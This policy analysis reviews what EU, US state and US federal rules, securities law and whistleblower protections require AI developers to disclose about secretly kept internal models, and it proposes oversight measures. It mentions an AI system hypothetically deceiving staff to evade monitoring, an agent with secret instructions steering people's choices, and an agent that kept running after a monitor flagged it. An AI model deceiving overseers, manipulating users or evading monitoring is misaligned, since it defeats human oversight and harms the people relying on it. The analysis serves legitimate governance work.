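Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with EU law. The Code requires them to assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents even before release. But they only have to submit a detailed report on the model itself when they place it on the market. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that this report must describe how the company uses the model to develop or evaluate other models.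 A regulator would want to know that long before release.

The American federal government has relied on voluntary measures. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for officials to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. O'Brien reported later that month that the framework was unfinished. Because the vetting period is tied to public release, it never begins for a model that the company does not plan to release.

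September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals more directly with what happens inside the companies that signed it, covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An auditor could discover a hidden model, but the accord sets no legal penalty for a company that keeps the auditor away from that model.

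| Rule | Covers internal use? | Who is told | When | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, if the use is in the EU | European Commission | Two weeks after passing the training threshold; after serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months by default; incidents within 15 days | No independent checker | $1 million per violation |
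| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months by default; incidents within 72 hours | No independent checker | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | State emergency agency | Every three months by default; incidents within 72 hours | Independent auditor from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| June executive order | No | Federal government | Up to 30 days before public release | Federal officials | None |
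| White House accord | Partly, through internal controls | Board committee and auditor | No legal deadline | External auditor | None |

All three states shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger. The information on Illinois penalties comes from a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

### What employees can report

When a company conceals a model, regulators may depend on an employee to tell them about it. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing a *covered employee* for warning the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act.

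SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trained the model or an accountant who paid for its computing might not qualify. An older California law protects employees more generally if they report a violation of the law. But keeping a superintelligence secret may not violate any law, so an engineer who reports it could have less protection than one who reports unpaid overtime. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who go to journalists, as Mills's sources did.

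Large developers must let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and must update them every month. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, so directors could learn of a project that the chief executive had hidden from them. If a report accuses the chief executive, the company may withhold it from him but doesn't have to.

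The California Legislature also made retaliation cases easier for employees to win. If an employee shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them the same way anyway. Illinois has similar rules and lets employees use a state hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, while New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions.

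### What a listed company must tell its shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, which gave it disclosure duties that OpenAI, still private, does not have. American securities law requires a listed company to publish quarterly and annual reports and to disclose certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a serious cyberattack, usually within four business days. The company doesn't have to announce everything investors would like to know, and finishing a new model is not among the events it must disclose.

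In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that shareholders can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, even if the company left something out of a required report. They can still sue over half-truths, which matters for Anthropic because it has already said a good deal. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus in November that it might soon reach "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as defined in its safety policy. If Anthropic reached that point and then told investors only that it *might* happen, they would have a good argument that the statement was misleading.

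Companies must also discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their results. A superintelligence that a company never sold might barely change the company's revenue at first, so its lawyers could argue that the next report didn't need to mention the system. That argument would get weaker once the company moved large amounts of computing power to the system.

Insider trading rules could be a bigger obstacle to secrecy. Executives who knew about the system couldn't lawfully trade the company's shares until the public knew too, and the company couldn't safely sell new shares without disclosing the system. A secret project that was short of money would therefore struggle to raise more, though Anthropic already had plenty.

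If the company is publicly listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The Securities and Exchange Commission can pay informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in larger cases. That could partly make up for the shares an employee would lose by speaking out, but the report would have to show that the company had misled investors, not just that it had endangered the public.

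### A system finished on 1 March

Suppose a listed company finishes a superintelligent system on 1 March 2027 and keeps it secret. The company trained the system with more than 10^26 operations, and only its staff in California and New York use it.

| Who | What the company owes them | By when |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Nothing specific to the system until release | No deadline |
| Congress and the President | Nothing | No deadline |
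| California and New York regulators | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | About 1 June at the latest, on the default schedule |
| Shareholders | Annual and quarterly reports that do not mislead | End of March and mid-May |
| The company's directors | Covered employees' internal warnings | Within about three months of a warning |

The company would also have to give Illinois a summary if the Act applied to it and this duty had begun. A European office might bring the system under EU law, and the company could then have to notify the Commission by mid-March.

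An accident would bring the dates forward. Suppose the system starts deceiving staff to avoid monitoring, and the company realises on 12 April that this has materially increased catastrophic risk. It would have to tell New York by 15 April and California by 27 April.

At Agent-4's pace in *AI 2027*, the three months between summaries would contain about 13 years of algorithmic progress, though the interval is reasonable for an ordinary business. The state officials who received the summary would also have to recognise what it meant, and SB 53 gives them no power to stop the work. The law does prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a cover story would be illegal, but a company willing to pay a $1 million penalty could still tell one.

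Suppose the chief executive tells the President about the system, and they sign a classified contract that forbids the company to tell anyone else. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. California could therefore lose its right to a summary in the case that most worries people who want Congress to have a say.

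### What Congress has proposed

No federal statute yet fills these gaps. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would forbid them to release a system unless they complied. A company that kept its system internal would still break the law by refusing to take part. But Kwon and Casper point out that the ban on release would be no penalty for a company with no release planned, and officials might never learn about the system.

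The bill also calls for options to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalisation. This would give Congress a plan to consider, but it wouldn't authorise the President to seize a company.

Two bills introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 focus more on emergencies. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Jay Obernolte, would require companies to have safety frameworks, set up independent organisations to verify them, and give emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Such powers could have been valuable during the Hugging Face break-in, but a secretary can't use them to stop a project that nobody has reported.

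In November, Pistillo and colleagues still described all three as proposals. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal act could leave officials knowing less than they do under the state laws.

### What better disclosure would include

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose details about their internal models. A company would describe how its models perform on tests of AI research, which tasks it gives them, how long they work without human direction, and who has access. It would also explain how it had tested its safeguards and which uses it had banned. The proposal covers any model that does sensitive internal work, even if customers can use it too, so a company couldn't avoid reporting on a model by selling limited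 access to it.

Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. For the system finished on 1 March, this could mean a report that month instead of in June. Perhaps the most useful number would be the share of internal computing that runs unreleased models, since a sudden rise could reveal a secret project even if the company described its purpose vaguely. Test scores are less reliable because, as they admit, the best models may be close to the maximum on the tests they recommend.

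Apollo Research wants a federal centre to set a common standard for measuring how well people still oversee AI agents. In the report on Handoff, Pistillo and colleagues propose that the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) create a task force for this. The measurements would come mainly from deliberate tests, in which a company would plant flaws, such as a hidden weakness in some code, and count how many got past both its AI monitors and its human reviewers. Airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

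The standard would also measure how long people take to stop harmful activity. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A sudden rush of warnings could take much longer to clear. At Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 human reviews a week, 5,000 flagged transcripts would take nearly two years. Pistillo and colleagues accept that staff could work faster in an emergency, so this estimate is more an illustration than a forecast.

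Companies would also list the decisions that only humans may make, such as approving a large training run, and report any that an agent made anyway. Human approval alone may not be much of a safeguard. In one trial, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. Apollo would therefore plant bad proposals to see how often people rejected them.

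Officials would learn a lot from these measures about an honest company, but less about a dishonest one, which could run the tests on its ordinary research and leave out the secret project. For this reason, Pistillo and colleagues want government or independent assessors to check the figures. They also doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run.

Embedded evaluators, working inside the company, could provide that check. Pistillo and colleagues cite the White House accord and a September order by California's governor as signs of government interest in the idea. There is also some evidence that outsiders find things staff miss. According to Charnock and colleagues, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

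To find a hidden system, an evaluator would need the company's computing records as well as its list of models. If a tenth of the chips were running something that wasn't on the list, the evaluator could ask what it was. The company could still keep the evaluator away from some machines, but then it would have to falsify its computing totals or explain the gap.

The law would also have to specify whom the evaluator must tell. Otherwise, a confidentiality agreement might bar the evaluator from sharing alarming findings. SB 53 would not help much, because lawmakers removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, and an evaluator employed by another organisation isn't the developer's employee. A good statute would require evaluators to report any undisclosed frontier model to a named regulator within a day or two, and would protect them for doing so. Illinois's rules on auditors' independence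 would be a sensible starting point for deciding who could serve as an evaluator.

### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies can fairly object to publishing everything, because a report on how a company divides its computing could reveal to competitors that it had started a large training run. Charnock and colleagues would publish only general summaries and send the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Companies could publish some facts, such as how an internal model is related to a public one, after a delay. SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. But protecting secrets from competitors does not justify hiding the system's existence from a regulator or the company's own directors.

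Security is a more serious concern. Sending weights to a government laboratory, as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would allow, gives spies another place to steal them from. Detailed descriptions of safeguards could also help an attacker, or the AI system itself, get around them. It would be safer for evaluators to examine the weights on the company's own machines and send the government only their findings. Those findings would still attract foreign spies, and three state offices with ordinary computer networks would be poor places to keep them. One well-protected federal office would be better if it had to share what it learned with Congress and the states' most senior officials.

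The burden on the companies should be modest. Most duties in the state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and these companies already run many of the tests that regulators would want to see. Frequent reports could still take up the time of safety researchers, who are scarce. A fixed set of questions would help, as would a rule that one report satisfies every state.

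Governments may struggle to hire people who can tell a routine risk summary from an alarming one, because AI companies pay them far more than a state emergency office can. New York will charge large developers to fund its office, which solves the budget problem if the state sets the charge high enough. The state could use that money to hire staff before the first summaries arrive in 2027.
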